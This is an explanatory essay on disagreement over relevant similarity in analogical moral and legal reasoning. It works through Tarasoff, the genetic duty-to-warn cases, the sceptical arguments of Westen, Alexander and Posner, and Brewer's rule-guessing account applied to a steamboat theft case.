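# Disagreement over Relevant Similarity in Analogical Moral Reasoning

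## Agreeing on past cases and disagreeing about a new one

Analogical moral reasoning means deciding what to do in a new situation by comparing it with an earlier one whose outcome people already accept. Judges in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, routinely reason this way, as do hospital ethics committees and children who argue that they should be allowed to stay up late because an older sister was. The method is attractive where people disagree about moral theory, because people who share few general principles may still agree that a particular doctor acted rightly in a particular case. But any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways and different in indefinitely many others, so someone has to decide which similarities matter. People who agree about every past case can disagree about which ones matter, and they will then often disagree about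 the new case.

The *source case*, or precedent, is the past case whose verdict the parties accept or have to accept. The *target case* is the new one, whose verdict they dispute. A *verdict* is only the outcome, such as liable or not liable, permitted or forbidden. A *rationale* is the reason someone gives for that outcome, at the time or years later. A *relevant similarity* is a shared feature that gives a reason to treat the two cases alike, and most features that any two cases share do not. Relevance also depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

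Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The verdict in the source case was right, or at any rate it stands.
2. The target case shares certain features with the source case.
3. The two cases also differ in certain ways.
4. The shared features justified the verdict in the source case, and none of the differences defeats that justification in the target case.
5. So the target case should get the same verdict.

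Two people can agree completely on lines 1 to 3 and still disagree about line 4, because line 4 contains a rationale and a verdict alone does not supply one.

The encyclopedia's example comes from the law of rape. Suppose the courts have settled that a woman's consent is void if a man got it by impersonating her husband, and a new case involves a man who impersonated a woman's boyfriend. On one rationale, what matters is that the woman chose intimacy with one particular person, and that covers the boyfriend too. On another, what matters is that the deceived wife unknowingly commits adultery, a different kind of act from the one she agreed to, and that doesn't apply to an unmarried woman. Both rationales fit the settled verdict, so a lawyer who only met cases about husbands might never find out which one she held.

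### Precedent and analogy

Lawyers distinguish between arguments from precedent and arguments from analogy, which people treat as the same in ordinary speech. In an argument from precedent, in the strict sense, the earlier case is the *same* as the later one in every relevant respect. The court must follow it even if the judges now think it mistaken, unless they have the power to overrule it and do so. In an argument from analogy, the earlier case is only *similar*. The court gives it some weight, depending on how close the analogy is, and considers it along with everything else.

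A judge who does not want to follow a precedent may be able to *distinguish* it by pointing to a difference that justifies another verdict, but she may not rely on a ground that implies the precedent was wrong. Analogies do not bind a court in this way, since a court that finds the old rationale unpersuasive can decline to extend it. For example, the common law long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century many people found the rule archaic and objectionable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

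Precedent and analogy differ in force, but both need a judgment of relevance. No two cases are identical, so "the same" cannot mean "identical", and defining it as "the same in all relevant respects" still leaves open which respects are relevant.

Moral argument outside the courtroom is mostly closer to analogy than to precedent, because people do not usually treat their own past decisions as binding. Someone faced with an awkward comparison can accept that the cases are alike, name a difference between them, or decide that the old verdict was a mistake. Giving up the old verdict is often sensible, but the puzzle here concerns people who still agree about the past case.

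### A death threat and an inherited cancer

The source case for much of what follows is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but found him rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior directed that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

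Most of that story comes from the parents' complaint. The court was deciding only whether their claim could go forward, not whether the therapists had been negligent. It held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else, or who should have concluded this by professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the potential victim is one way to do this, and telling the police may be another. The therapists objected that patients will not speak openly without a promise of confidentiality. The majority accepted that confidentiality was important, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

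Even the judges who let the claim proceed disagreed about why. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because, on the parents' account, the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He would not hold therapists liable for failing to predict violence, as the majority would, because he thought such predictions inherently unreliable. People who accept the outcome in *Tarasoff* can therefore rely on either the majority's wider rationale or Mosk's narrower one.

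In the target case, a doctor is treating a patient for a cancer that runs in families. The patient's relatives may carry the same mutation but don't know this, and early testing would give them a good chance of preventing the disease or catching it in time. The doctor urges the patient to tell them, but the patient refuses and forbids the doctor to do it. We can ask whether the doctor *may* warn them anyway and whether she *must*. These questions are separate, because someone can think the doctor is permitted to break the confidence without thinking she does wrong by keeping it. *Tarasoff* is about a duty, so it bears most directly on "must".

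Four features of *Tarasoff* speak for a warning:

- The harm was serious.
- The person at risk was identifiable.
- A warning could have helped her.
- The patient himself was the source of the danger.

The cancer case shares the serious harm, the identifiable person and the useful warning, at least on the facts as given. It is much less clear whether the patient is the source of the danger. Unlike Poddar, the patient is not going to do anything to anyone, and any mutation the relatives carry has been there since conception. A parent can be the biological source of a child's mutation, but a patient's sister inherited hers from the same parent as the patient did. One might also say that a patient who forbids the warning has become a danger to the relatives by preventing their rescue, though this stretches the word "danger" a good deal.

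If a new case lacks a dangerous patient, whether that matters depends on which rationale one takes from *Tarasoff*, and the opinion contains support for at least two. Formally, the court bases the duty on the therapist's "special relation" to the patient. The common law does not ordinarily require people to control others, or to warn of what others may do, but it makes an exception for someone who stands in such a relation to the dangerous person. On this reading, the duty exists because the danger comes from the therapist's own patient, so there is no duty without a dangerous patient. Towards the end of its reasoning, though, the majority also writes that society can hardly tolerate the risk that comes from a therapist's "concealed knowledge". The judges had a lethal patient in mind, but the same concern can apply to other dangers. If the duty exists because a professional knows of a grave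 danger to someone who is unaware of it, the cancer case fits about as well as the original.

The California judges themselves reached their verdict partly by analogy. They cited decisions from other states that held doctors liable for failing to diagnose a contagious disease, or for failing to warn the patient's family about one. Contagion is partly like the mutation and partly like the murder threat. An infected patient need not intend any harm, so a "source of danger" need not be malicious. But the infection travels from the patient to somebody else, and relatives who know about it can keep away, whereas they cannot avoid a gene they were born with.

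### What three courts treated as relevant

Courts have had to rule on real versions of the genetic case, and they did not pick out the same features.

Marianne New was treated in 1987 for a heritable thyroid cancer. Three years later her adult daughter, Heidi Pate, learned that she had it too. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Pate sued her mother's doctors for not telling her mother to have the children tested. A lower appeal court rejected the claim and refused to extend the contagion decisions to inherited disease. The Supreme Court of Florida revived the claim on a ground that had little to do with dangerous patients. It reasoned that if, as Pate alleged, good medical practice called for a warning, that practice was obviously meant to benefit the children as well as the patient, so a doctor who knew of the children owed the duty to them too. The justices did not cite *Tarasoff*. They drew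 their comparisons from other professions, and one decision they relied on mentions that a lawyer who prepares a will has an obligation to the people meant to inherit.

They then held that a doctor always discharges this duty by warning the patient. They reasoned that the law usually forbade doctors to tell anyone else without permission, that patients could ordinarily be expected to pass the warning on, and that tracking down relatives would be too heavy a burden. The second reason fails when a patient refuses to pass the warning on, and nobody in *Pate* had refused to do so.

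The New Jersey case began much earlier, in 1956, when the surgeon George Pack operated on Robert Batkin for colon cancer with multiple polyposis, a condition in which polyps spread through the bowel (*Safer v. Estate of Pack*, New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 1996). Batkin died in 1964, when his daughter Donna was ten. In 1990, at thirty-six, she was diagnosed with polyposis and a cancer that had already spread. She sued Pack's estate, arguing that doctors of his time knew the condition was hereditary and that, without treatment, it always leads to cancer.

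The trial judge dismissed the claim, distinguishing inherited disease from infection and threats of violence. The judge reasoned that in a genetic case "the harm is already present within the non-patient child" and the patient does nothing to cause it. The judge thought a duty to warn depended on the patient being the source of the danger. The appeal court, citing *Tarasoff* among other authorities, saw "no essential difference" between the genetic threat and the others, above all in how foreseeable the harm was. The appeal judges emphasized that the people at risk are easy to identify and that a timely warning can avert or reduce serious harm. They added that the new duty would be narrow because a genetic risk is by its nature a family matter. Unlike the Florida court, they declined to hold that telling the patient is always enough, and they required reasonable steps to get the information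 to those it affects or make it available for their benefit. They left open what a doctor should do if the patient had demanded silence, since there was no direct evidence that Batkin had. As in Florida, the ruling only allowed the claim to continue.

In the English case, the patient did refuse to let his doctors tell his daughter about his disease, and they did not tell her. He had Huntington's, a fatal neurological disorder that each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting. According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020), he had killed his wife in 2007, and after his conviction for manslaughter he was living in a secure hospital when doctors investigated him for the disease. His daughter, whom the courts called ABC, was pregnant. She later sued, arguing that the doctors should have told her in time to end the pregnancy.

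NHS Resolution's *Case of note* records that a judge struck out the claim in 2015 at the request of the body that handles negligence claims against the health service. The Court of Appeal restored it two years later. Lord Justice Irwin considered two American decisions, *Safer* and *Tarasoff*, though neither bound him. The social-care charity CASCAIDr reports in *ABC v St Georges Healthcare NHS Trust* (2018) that he found the risk in *Tarasoff* less predictable and less quantifiable than the risk in ABC's case. A difference such as this can strengthen a comparison. In *Tarasoff* the psychiatric profession told the court that its forecasts of violence were wrong more often than right, whereas a parent's Huntington's diagnosis gives a child's odds almost exactly.

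At the trial in 2020 Mrs Justice Yip found an unusual duty. The HKU Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others* explains that the trust that ran the father's hospital had to balance the daughter's interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in medical confidentiality, and then act on the result. The duty depended mainly on how close the relationship was between the daughter and the particular defendant. According to NHS Resolution's summary, the hospital trust's relationship with her was close enough and the geneticists' was not. ABC still lost, because the judge found that the trust had carried out the balancing properly and was not satisfied that an earlier warning would have led ABC to end the pregnancy. The judge also did not create a general right for relatives to be told. MedicalBrief quotes her as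 saying that this was "not a free-standing duty of disclosure".

These three rulings may not answer the same question. The courts worked under different confidentiality laws and with different diseases, and only ABC's father is known to have refused. A Florida judge and an English judge might have agreed completely about the ethics and still ruled differently. The disagreement within *Safer* is better evidence, because two courts in the same state looked at the same thin record, and one treated a difference as decisive while the other set it aside.

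### Four kinds of dispute

Two people who both accept *Tarasoff* and disagree about the cancer case may be disagreeing about any of four things.

The first is what happened, including whether Pack told Batkin that his disease was hereditary. Batkin's widow testified that Pack had spoken to her only of a "blockage" or an "infection", and had told her not to worry about the children. But there was possible evidence that Donna had rectal examinations as a child, which suggests that somebody had disclosed the risk. The size of her risk was also open to argument. Records and expert witnesses settle such questions, if anything does. A person can answer them without any view about which similarities matter, so they are not disputes about relevant similarity, however much depends on them.

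People can also agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a feature is *present*. CMPA's *Medico-legal matters*, guidance from the body that defends Canadian doctors, lists the conditions under which privacy law generally allows disclosure without consent: the risk of serious bodily harm must be imminent, it must fall on an identifiable person or group, and the warning must be reasonably likely to avert or limit it. People may agree that a patient has a mutation now and may develop cancer in twenty years, but disagree about whether that risk is "imminent". More laboratory work might make the odds more precise, but it would not settle whether the word applies. People may likewise agree that a patient has stayed silent but disagree about whether that makes the patient a source of danger.

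People can agree that a case has or lacks a feature and still disagree about whether that feature matters. Both courts in *Safer* could accept that Batkin did nothing to endanger his daughter, but they differed over whether that was a reason to treat her case differently from the contagion cases.

Finally, people can disagree about *weight*. Hardly anyone in this litigation denied that confidentiality counts for something. The California majority ranked it below the safety of a threatened person, Florida's justices treated it as one reason to limit the duty to a conversation with the patient, and Mrs Justice Yip defined the duty as a duty to weigh confidentiality against other interests. Two conscientious doctors could do this weighing for the same patient who refuses disclosure and reach opposite conclusions.

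Disputes about presence, relevance and weight all concern relevant similarity, since each bears on whether the cases share something that gives a strong enough reason to treat them alike. They are easy to confuse. A doctor who says "it makes no difference that the patient isn't dangerous" may mean that the point is irrelevant, or only that a relative's life outweighs it. We can test which she means by making the other considerations more evenly balanced, for example by supposing that early testing would improve the relative's chances only slightly. If she now decides against a warning because the patient is harmless, she gave that fact some weight all along. If it still plays no part in her answer, she thinks it irrelevant. Her opponent will then want to know what entitles her to leave it out, and some philosophers think nobody can answer that without appealing to contested values.

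## The view that values decide which similarities count

The best-known argument for this view comes from three American legal writers: the law professors Peter Westen and Larry Alexander, and Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge. They wrote about law and had different targets, but together their claims make one argument:

1. Any two cases are alike in some respects and unlike in others.
2. So the mere fact that they are alike cannot settle which respects matter.
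3. To pick out the respects that matter, a person needs a rule or a value.
4. That rule or value then decides the target case, and the precedent does not.

This view involves scepticism about analogy, but it does not depend on scepticism about morality. In *Bad Beginnings* (1996), Alexander writes of "correct moral principles" and thinks people can reason their way to them. He denies only that comparing cases is a separate way of reasoning, with a force of its own.

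### Westen on treating like cases alike

Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argues that the principle that we should treat like people alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Burton sets out the reasoning in a reply, *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982). If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it means alike in at least one respect, the principle requires the same treatment for everybody, because any two people share something. Both readings are absurd, so "alike" must mean alike in the respects that morally matter. We can't say which respects those are until we have a moral standard for how to treat people. Once we have that standard, we can apply it to each person separately, so the principle of equality adds nothing.

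Alexander's example of a speed limit shows how this works for cases. One driver is going sixty-five miles an hour in a Toyota, another sixty-five in an Acura, and a third fifty in a Honda. If the limit is fifty-five, the Toyota is like the Acura and unlike the Honda because the first two are speeding. The limit also determines whether the Toyota's driver can be fined, so a police officer doesn't need to know about the Acura to fine her.

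If Westen is right, anyone who calls the cancer case "like" *Tarasoff* is already applying some standard for when a professional must break a confidence. We could apply that standard directly to the doctor, and the case of the murdered student would only illustrate it.

### Fifteen rationales for one verdict

We can check the second step with arithmetic. *Tarasoff* had four features in favour of a warning: a serious harm, an identifiable person at risk, a warning that could help, and a patient who was the source of the danger. If the court had announced its verdict without giving reasons, any one or more of these features could have justified it. Each feature either belongs to the rationale or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or 15 possible rationales after excluding the empty one.

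The cancer case has the first three features and, let us assume, lacks the fourth. A rationale covers it only if the dangerous patient plays no part in that rationale. There are 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7 of these: each of the three remaining features alone, the three pairs, and all three together. The other 8 include the dangerous patient, either alone or alongside some of the other features. Someone who holds one of those 8 has no reason from *Tarasoff* to require a warning in the cancer case. (In general, if a precedent has *n* favourable features and the target case lacks *k* of them, then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible rationales cover it.)

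All 15 fit the precedent equally well, because *Tarasoff* has all four features. So one doctor can hold one of the 7 and another doctor one of the 8, and studying the verdict more closely won't show either of them any mistake she may have made. The trial judge and the appeal judges in *Safer* came to disagree in roughly this way.

The numbers 7 and 8 are not odds. Some of the 15 rationales are silly, such as the one on which a therapist must speak up merely because he can identify somebody. The count also leaves out either-or rationales and considerations against a warning, such as confidentiality. Including them would only add possibilities.

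The real court did give reasons, and a later judge might treat them as binding. But she would then be following a rule the court laid down, and Alexander points out that she could deduce the result from that rule without analogy. Later judges need analogy only where they may set aside the stated rationale and keep the outcome, and the count applies in those cases.

### An elevator and a railway

Posner's main contribution is to the third step. He thinks the relevant features are usually picked out by a judgment about policy, meaning a judgment about what a legal rule is for and what would follow from extending it. He and his opponents both discuss *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, an 1896 New York case in which a thief robbed a passenger in his cabin at night. Innkeepers were strictly liable (liable even without fault) for thefts from guests' rooms, but railways were not strictly liable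 for thefts from their sleeping cars. The court called the steamboat a "floating inn" and held the company liable. But a steamboat cabin is also a good deal like a sleeping car, and Posner thinks the judges could choose between the two comparisons only on grounds of policy.

Posner returned to the subject in a review of a book by Lloyd Weinreb, a Harvard law professor who thinks that lawyers can compare cases without relying on a general rule. *Analogies* (2006), a law blog's response to the review, quotes his statement that reasoning by analogy "as a mode of judicial expression is a surface phenomenon". Patry (2006), in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning*, notes that Posner and Weinreb discuss the same three copyright cases, so their disagreement did not come from a lack of shared examples.

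The elevator case shows what annoys the sceptics. In *Wilmarth v. Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co.* (1914), the Supreme Court of California, which later decided *Tarasoff* in 1976, applied the law of common carriers to the owner of an elevator. A common carrier is a business that transports the public, such as a railway. It owes its passengers the highest degree of care, while most people owe each other only reasonable care. The judges discussed earlier decisions at length but did not explain what makes an elevator like a train.

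A short note on the case in the *Yale Law Journal* the next year did explain it. The writer thought the likeness was evident, because passengers in both must trust their lives to the people who operate the cars. The note concludes, "The law, recognizing this analogy, places similar duties upon both."

Anyone can observe that elevators and trains both move people about, and that an elevator stays inside one building while a railway takes all comers to many different places. But to say that the passengers' dependence matters and the differences don't is to judge how careful people should be when other people's lives depend on them, so "recognizing" is the wrong word for it. Someone who thought that railways owed extra care because they offer to carry the whole public could accept every railway verdict and still refuse to extend the duty to elevators.

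The note writer's judgment was sensible enough, but because he presented it as a likeness recognized in law, he never had to say how far it goes. A woman who accepts a lift from a friend also puts her life in the driver's hands, and the note leaves it unclear whether the friend owes her the highest degree of care. In *Safer* the appeal judges also said they saw "no essential difference", but they gave reasons that a critic can dispute.

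A person may see a relevant similarity immediately, without consciously consulting a rule, as some defenders of analogy believe trained lawyers do. That would not answer the sceptics, who ask what could justify the comparison once someone challenges it.

### Alexander's two kinds of justification

Alexander makes the strongest claim of the three. He thinks a court can justify a decision only by showing that it is morally right, all things considered, or that it follows from an authoritative rule, such as a statute or a rule laid down by a higher court. These two justifications, he writes, "exhaust the field". He accepts following precedent, since a court with the authority to do so can bind later courts by laying down a rule. But he denies that judges can justify a decision merely by finding the past case most like their own and following its outcome.

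Alexander's reason is that a judge has three options, none of which helps the defender of analogy. First, she might list similarities and differences and declare that the new case is more like one group of precedents than another. But she hasn't shown that the similarities are relevant, so her conclusion has no rational force. Second, she might show that they are relevant by citing a rule or a correct moral principle. This is respectable, but it is ordinary reasoning from rules and principles rather than analogy. Third, she might cite a principle that no court ever stated but that is somehow implicit in past outcomes. Alexander has a separate objection to this option.

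Alexander accepts that moral reasoning itself makes heavy use of cases. He is willing to assume that the right method in ethics is *reflective equilibrium*, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases to each other until they fit. But he thinks legal analogy differs from this method in several ways. A person seeking reflective equilibrium relies in the end on her own judgments about cases and treats other people's as evidence. She may give more weight to the Harvard philosophy department than to the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas, whereas a judge reasoning by analogy has to do the opposite. She can also drop an old judgment if she decides it was wrong, which the judge cannot do. And she can invent cases and change their facts, while the judge has only the facts that an earlier court chose to record with its own rationale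 in mind.

These contrasts seem right, and they limit what Alexander has shown. Members of a hospital ethics committee who accept *Tarasoff* because they think it was rightly decided are relying on their own judgment, which they may revise. They can also vary the facts. Suppose Poddar had told his psychologist that a friend of his was planning to kill Tatiana. The threatened harm, the person at risk and the usefulness of a warning are all unchanged, but the patient is no longer the source of the danger. A committee member who is sure that the psychologist should still warn Tatiana has learned from this case, before she had any principle to state, that she doesn't think the duty to warn requires a dangerous patient.

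Alexander could accept all of this as ordinary moral reasoning, so his claim that there are only two kinds of justification is a weak objection to using cases in ethics, though a stronger one to the idea that such cases could replace moral views. Her answer about the friend expresses a view about what professionals owe to people in danger, and someone with a different view might answer differently.

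### Principles drawn from mistaken precedents

Alexander thinks the defenders of analogy end up relying on the third option, citing a principle implicit in past outcomes. He considers its most promising form to be the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory, on which judges look for the morally best principles that fit the past decisions. He also discusses Scott Brewer's account, in which a judge guesses at a rule that would explain the cases and then tests it against background reasons. He objects to all such theories because some past decisions were wrong.

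Alexander compares the judge to a zoologist who takes over a half-finished project of sorting animals into fish and mammals. Her predecessor has listed the flounder, the mackerel, the whale shark, the whale and the porpoise as fish, and the elephant, the bat, the kangaroo and the pig as mammals. She must accept this list as authoritative, and she now has to classify a seal. It resembles both the porpoise, which is listed as a fish, and the bat, which is listed as a mammal. Alexander thinks she can only choose arbitrarily, because only the correct principles of classification would tell her which similarities count, and her predecessor's mistakes prevent her from using those principles. He adds that her answer will probably depend on which animals she classifies first, although it shouldn't.

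The example proves slightly less than he wants. All nine entries fit a simple principle that animals living entirely in water are fish and the rest are mammals. Seals come ashore to breed, so this principle makes them mammals. But the list also fits the principle that animals living *mainly* in water are fish, which makes seals fish. The zoologist has no reason to care about either principle if she wants to get the biology right, though a harbour official who only wants to know which animals he might meet at sea could find the first one useful. So a list that contains mistakes can still have a principle behind it, but that principle may not justify anything for the purpose at hand.

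The objection is more serious in law, where the purpose is presumably to do justice. Alexander's example is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation under the formula "separate but equal". A judge who must find the principle that justifies *Plessy* and similar decisions has to ask what would be morally right in a world where segregation was right. Alexander compares this to asking what seals would be if porpoises were fish. He thinks the best answer, if there is one, is to follow correct moral principles everywhere except in the cases already decided wrongly, which in practice means just following correct moral principles.

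A defender of analogy might say that courts reach the right outcomes even when their reasons are poor. Alexander asks why judges would be infallible about outcomes but fallible about reasons. If they were infallible about outcomes, they would not need a method of reasoning, which could only lead them astray.

A better reply is that equality may require us to treat today's litigants as we treated yesterday's, even where that treatment was a mistake. Alexander calls this Dworkin's strongest argument but rejects it. He argues that courts have decided some past cases rightly and others wrongly, so treating a new litigant like those who were wrongly treated means treating him unlike those who were rightly treated. He also thinks a past mistake gives us no reason to repeat it, since otherwise executing one innocent person would give us some reason to execute another.

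The execution example involves a harm, and benefits may not work the same way. If a hospital compensates one family by mistake, a second family in the same position might feel wronged when it gets nothing. But we would still need a view about fairness to say whether that feeling is justified, and to that extent the example supports the sceptics.

The problem of bad beginnings is less pressing for two people who both think *Tarasoff* was right than for a judge, who may have to follow decisions she deplores. The two could both be wrong about *Tarasoff*, but neither has to justify something she believes is unjustified.

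### Whether the value has to be contested

The first three steps of the sceptical argument look sound. But judgments of relevant similarity can depend on values that nobody disputes. In the speed-limit example, nobody will argue that the make of car should matter. The three steps therefore don't support the common conclusion that these judgments are only as secure as the moral disagreements behind them.

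The same is true of much of the cancer case. Almost everyone would agree that a doctor has no duty to break a confidence over a trivial harm, or to give a warning that cannot help. If we accept both points, any sensible rationale for *Tarasoff* must include the serious harm and the useful warning. These two shared values rule out 11 of the 15 combinations. The remaining four are those two features alone, those two with the identifiable person, those two with the dangerous patient, and all four features together. The first two cover the cancer case and the last two do not, so most of the disagreement is about whether the rationale must include the dangerous patient.

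Even there the dispute need not be about values. Alexander observes in a footnote that people may disagree about ultimate moral principles, or may agree on the principles but disagree about what they require in a particular case. Two doctors might both think that confidentiality matters mainly because it keeps patients coming to the clinic, but disagree about whether a few warnings to relatives would frighten patients away from genetic testing. They may well express this as a disagreement about whether *Tarasoff* is a good comparison, but a survey of patients would do more to settle it than ethical argument would.

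We cannot infer that two people hold different values just because they disagree about an analogy. We would have to find out what each thinks the verdict depends on, and why.

### Whether the precedent drops out

The fourth step is the weakest. It assumes that we can start with the rule and then apply it without comparing further cases, which Burton denies. He imagines one state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another that makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Both kinds of hanging express a political opinion in a way, and neither involves saying anything. To decide whether the first law is valid, a court has to ask whether hanging an effigy is importantly like making a speech against the governor, which the constitution protects, and whether hanging the actual governor is importantly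 like hanging one's spouse, which it does not protect. The court cannot answer these questions from the words of the rule.

Burton finds several such choices in applying any rule. Somebody has to choose the rule, interpret its words, describe the facts, interpret that description, and decide whether the two match. Only the last step looks like deduction, and it depends on all the others. He concludes that if Westen's argument shows that equality is empty, it also shows that rules are empty, and that we should keep both.

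This applies fairly directly to the cancer case. Suppose the doctors agree that a professional must warn when her patient endangers somebody. They still have to decide whether a patient who forbids a life-saving warning "endangers" his sister, and the natural way to do that is to compare him with people who clearly do endanger others and people who clearly don't. Poddar is then relevant again, as a clear example of someone who does. Burton's argument shows that people who have stated a rule still need cases to apply it, though the comparison still depends on values, since someone has to decide which similarities to Poddar are important.

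Past cases matter in other ways too, and Alexander (1998) lists some of them in *The Banality of Legal Reasoning*. He says that a court reasoning in a purely moral way will consider how people have relied on past decisions, the moral wisdom those decisions may contain, and the limits of its own time, foresight and wisdom. For example, a patient who agreed to a genetic test because the clinic had always kept results private has a complaint if the clinic later changes its practice. Alexander insists that norms reached in this way only appear to come from precedent. Whether we call this precedent may matter little to the patient, since the old practice has changed what the clinic ought to do.

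Verdicts that both sides accept also rule out some rationales. Suppose the two doctors agree that a therapist had no duty to warn in a second case, where a patient threatened to kill somebody but gave no hint of whom. The harm was serious, the patient was dangerous, and we can assume a general alarm would have done some good. Any rationale that uses only those features would imply a duty to warn, so the doctors must either give it up or find a stronger reason for silence in this case. Giving up all such rationales removes 7 of the original 15. Together with the two uncontested values, this leaves 2. Both require serious harm, a useful warning and an identifiable person, but only the one that doesn't also require a dangerous patient covers the cancer case.

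The two doctors might then turn to the invented case in which Poddar reports his friend's plan. If both think the psychologist must warn Tatiana, the duty cannot require a dangerous patient, and on the four features counted so far it also covers the cancer case. But the doctor who opposes a warning can introduce a fifth feature. In both versions of Tatiana's story the harm was still to come from outside, whereas the relatives already carry the mutation. The trial judge in *Safer* relied on this difference. With five favourable features, *Tarasoff* has 31 possible rationales, and the cancer case, which lacks two of the features, still falls under only 7 of them, though the facts of the cases have not changed. The other doctor may answer that early testing can still prevent the disease, so it makes little difference where the harm begins. That is a claim about which rationale best justifies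 the verdict in *Tarasoff*, and the verdicts the doctors share so far are consistent with either answer.

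## The view that the best justification of past cases settles relevance

People can argue about which rationale best justifies *Tarasoff*, and some philosophers think that legal analogy consists of arguments of this kind. Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, and Dworkin (1982), in *Natural Law Revisited*, accept that judges need principles to determine what past cases imply. But they think a judge can work out the principle from the cases, with some help from moral argument. If they are right, the sceptics go too far when they say that the precedent plays no part in the reasoning.

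### Guessing a rule

Brewer wants to show that analogy has some rational force without treating it as a special gift of lawyers. In Alexander's summary, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A court doubts whether a new case is more like one group of precedents or another.
2. It guesses a rule that would sort the precedents correctly.
3. It looks for a rationale that would explain and justify the rule.
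4. If the rule, the rationale and the cases don't fit together, it changes something and tries again.
5. It applies the resulting rule to the new case.

The guess in the second stage is *abduction*, or reasoning from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is doing this, and she may be wrong because other diseases cause rashes too. Brewer admits that abduction is logically invalid and takes some imagination. But the guessed rule is checked afterwards, since it has to entail the verdict and sort the cases in a way that a plausible rationale supports.

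Most of the fifteen rationales for *Tarasoff* counted earlier are rules in this sense. Each specifies which features are enough for a duty to warn, but none explains why they should be enough, which Brewer's third stage requires.

The procedure also applies to distinguishing a case from earlier ones. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a stranger looked after a man's gravely ill son, and the father afterwards promised to repay the expenses but didn't. Earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. Chief Judge Parker of Massachusetts noticed that in all their cases the debt had once had a valid legal basis, which bankruptcy or some other rule of law had since removed. So he added the condition that a moral obligation is enough only if such a basis once existed. The father had never legally owed the stranger anything, so the court did not enforce his promise.

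A lawyer can almost always find a condition to add, because every new case differs from the old ones in some way. Brewer therefore distinguishes the added condition from the rationale that must explain and justify it. In *Safer*, the trial judge in effect added the condition that the harm must not already be present in the person at risk. The precedents allowed that condition, but the judge still needed a reason why a doctor's duty to speak should depend on it.

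### The theft on the steamboat

The steamboat case, which Alexander says is one of Brewer's own examples, is simple enough to take through every stage. O'Brien gives the facts in his opinion for New York's highest court, *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* Harry Adams took a cabin on the steamer *Drew* from New York to Albany on the night of 17 June 1889. He was on his way to St. Paul, Minnesota, and left $160 for his expenses in his clothes when he went to bed. He had locked the door and fastened the windows, but a thief apparently reached the money through the window. The jury found that Adams had not been careless and that the sum was reasonable. There was no proof that the company had been careless, so Adams could recover the money only if the company was strictly liable.

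An innkeeper would have been. But the same court had already refused to hold a railway strictly liable for money stolen from a passenger asleep in his berth. Here are three rules a judge might guess:

| A business is strictly liable for the theft if it | Inn | Sleeping car | Steamboat cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the traveller somewhere to sleep (*sleeping-place rule*) | Liable, as decided | Liable, contrary to the precedent | Liable |
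| gives the traveller a room he can lock (*locked-room rule*) | Liable, as decided | Not liable, as decided | Liable |
| houses travellers without transporting them (*housing-only rule*) | Liable, as decided | Not liable, as decided | Not liable |

The sleeping-place rule fails because it gives the wrong result for the railway. The locked-room rule and the housing-only rule both fit the two precedents, but they give opposite results for the steamboat, so a judge who looks only at the verdicts in the precedents cannot choose between these two rules.

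The rest of the law gives her some support. O'Brien points out that a carrier was already strictly liable for a passenger's baggage, including a reasonable amount of travel money packed in his trunk. If the housing-only rule were right, Adams could have recovered the $160 had it been stolen from his trunk, but not from his clothes, and O'Brien finds it hard to see a good reason for that difference. An innkeeper had to pay even though a guest keeps his clothes with him, which weakens the reply that the trunk is different because a passenger hands it over.

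The locked-room rule needs a rationale of its own. O'Brien says that the strict rule for innkeepers came from public policy, because guests have to place extraordinary trust in an innkeeper, which creates great temptation to fraud and danger of theft. He thinks this is equally true of a steamboat cabin. But this *deterrence rationale* doesn't explain the sleeping-car precedent. It is easier to steal from an open berth than through a fastened window, so a rule meant to prevent theft should apply to the railway at least as strongly.

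The opinion suggests several ways to resolve this. One is that sleeping cars are a modern invention which the old rules never covered, but O'Brien also calls steamboats "modern floating palaces", so this can't be the difference. A better one is that a passenger in an open berth doesn't expect the security of a locked cabin and has no right to. We could call this the *reliance rationale*: the business has to make good the security it led the traveller to rely on. It explains why the innkeeper is liable and the railway isn't, and it makes the steamboat's owner liable too.

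Moving from deterrence to reliance is an adjustment of the kind Brewer describes in the fourth stage. A judge who cared mainly about preventing theft could instead have kept the deterrence rationale and concluded that the sleeping-car decision was a mistake. A Nebraska court did apply the innkeepers' rule to sleeping cars. In *Williams v. Webb* (1899), the New York Appellate Term rejected that decision, reasoning that the rule would often cause hardship and injustice in this new kind of relationship. Courts also disagreed about boats. In *Dunn v. New Haven Steam Boat Co.*, a passenger with a berth seemed to be asking for an innkeeper's liability, but the court could find no parallel and required only ordinary care. The locked-room rule is consistent with that decision if the berth was open to other passengers, but the deterrence rationale again is not.

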